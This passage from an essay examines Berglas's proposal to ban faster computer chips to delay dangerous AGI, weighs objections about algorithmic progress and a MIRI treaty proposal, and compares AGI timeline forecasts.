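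These findings support Berglas's emphasis on software, but hardware still matters. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms largely by testing them, which requires chips.

### A ban on faster chips

Berglas saw no hope of stopping the programmers, because a small team might write the decisive program. He proposed instead to outlaw building faster chips, which requires large investments, many kinds of specialist and extremely complex machinery. He modeled this on the control of nuclear fuel, since a bomb is relatively easy to make for anyone with enough plutonium, but plutonium is very hard to make. Berglas added that nobody would welcome a safe and affordable plutonium-powered car as an answer to high fuel prices.

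Berglas thought that governments would ideally destroy existing processors too. In his view, people could do nearly all their useful computing with a 10-megahertz processor and one megabyte of memory, about what a desktop computer had in 1990 and a thousand times less powerful than the machines of 2012. They would mainly lose games with good graphics. He hoped this would delay disaster by "a few decades or centuries" and give researchers more time to work on friendly AI.

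Governments would at least know where to find the chip factories. According to *Slowing Moore's Law*, fewer than 14 companies made most of the world's chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC planned to spend more than $26 billion on one factory, about as much as the whole Manhattan Project cost in modern money.

The timing is a bigger problem. The ban could work only if an AGI needed more computing power than people already had, and Berglas admitted that existing machines might be enough, particularly if someone combined them into supercomputers. The requirement would also have to stay roughly constant. The plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall sixfold a year, but the computing power needed for a given result in AI has been falling at about that rate. If it kept doing so, better algorithms would make up for a thousandfold cut in hardware in

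ln 1000 / ln 6 ≈ 3.9 years,

which is a long way short of decades.

The best reply is that algorithms would not keep improving at that rate on the computers of 1990. Researchers with a thousandth of the computing power could run far fewer experiments and would miss any method whose advantages appear only in large models. The delay would therefore be longer than four years, though nobody can say how much longer. Any AGI that did appear would also run more slowly, and an improvement that might have taken it hours could take months.

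But if algorithms kept improving while chips did not, lifting the ban could produce a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention a related argument for developing AGI early, while hardware is still primitive enough to keep progress slow and gradual.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an international agreement that would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of AI training. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce both limits, and people could still use today's safe applications. Restricting research addresses the objection about algorithms, but research is much easier to hide than a chip factory. The proposal relies heavily on verification because the parties do not trust each other.

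Berglas had given up on his own plan by December 2014. Sotala and Yampolskiy report in a footnote that he told them he no longer believed anyone could effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent AGI.

### How soon?

Berglas gave no year or probability in the essay or the extracts. In the book's description, he asks when researchers are likely to solve the difficult problems but does not suggest a date. He comes closest to a forecast in the title *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren*, which implies that dangerous AI will arrive while the grandchildren of people who were adults in 2008 are still alive, so probably within about a century.

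This range was common at the time. Sotala and Yampolskiy found that many researchers expected AGI within 20 to 100 years, which from 2014 means between 2034 and 2114. They also warned that experts disagreed too much for anyone to be confident about whether AGI was near. People who make such forecasts rarely learn the outcome soon enough to improve their later forecasts.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives more precise dates for when AI will beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests. Both dates assume that the milestone arrives this century, so allowing for the chance that it does not would make them later. On the other hand, the poll took place in April and May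 2026, before some of the year's most impressive results.

Either date would fall within the grandchildren's lifetimes. But Berglas thought self-improvement could begin once a computer was about as good at programming as people are, which is much easier than beating top professionals in every office job. If he was right about what happens next, self-improvement could start well before 2047 and the other occupations would soon follow. But if people still have to do even a tenth of the work in AI research, the two milestones could be years apart.
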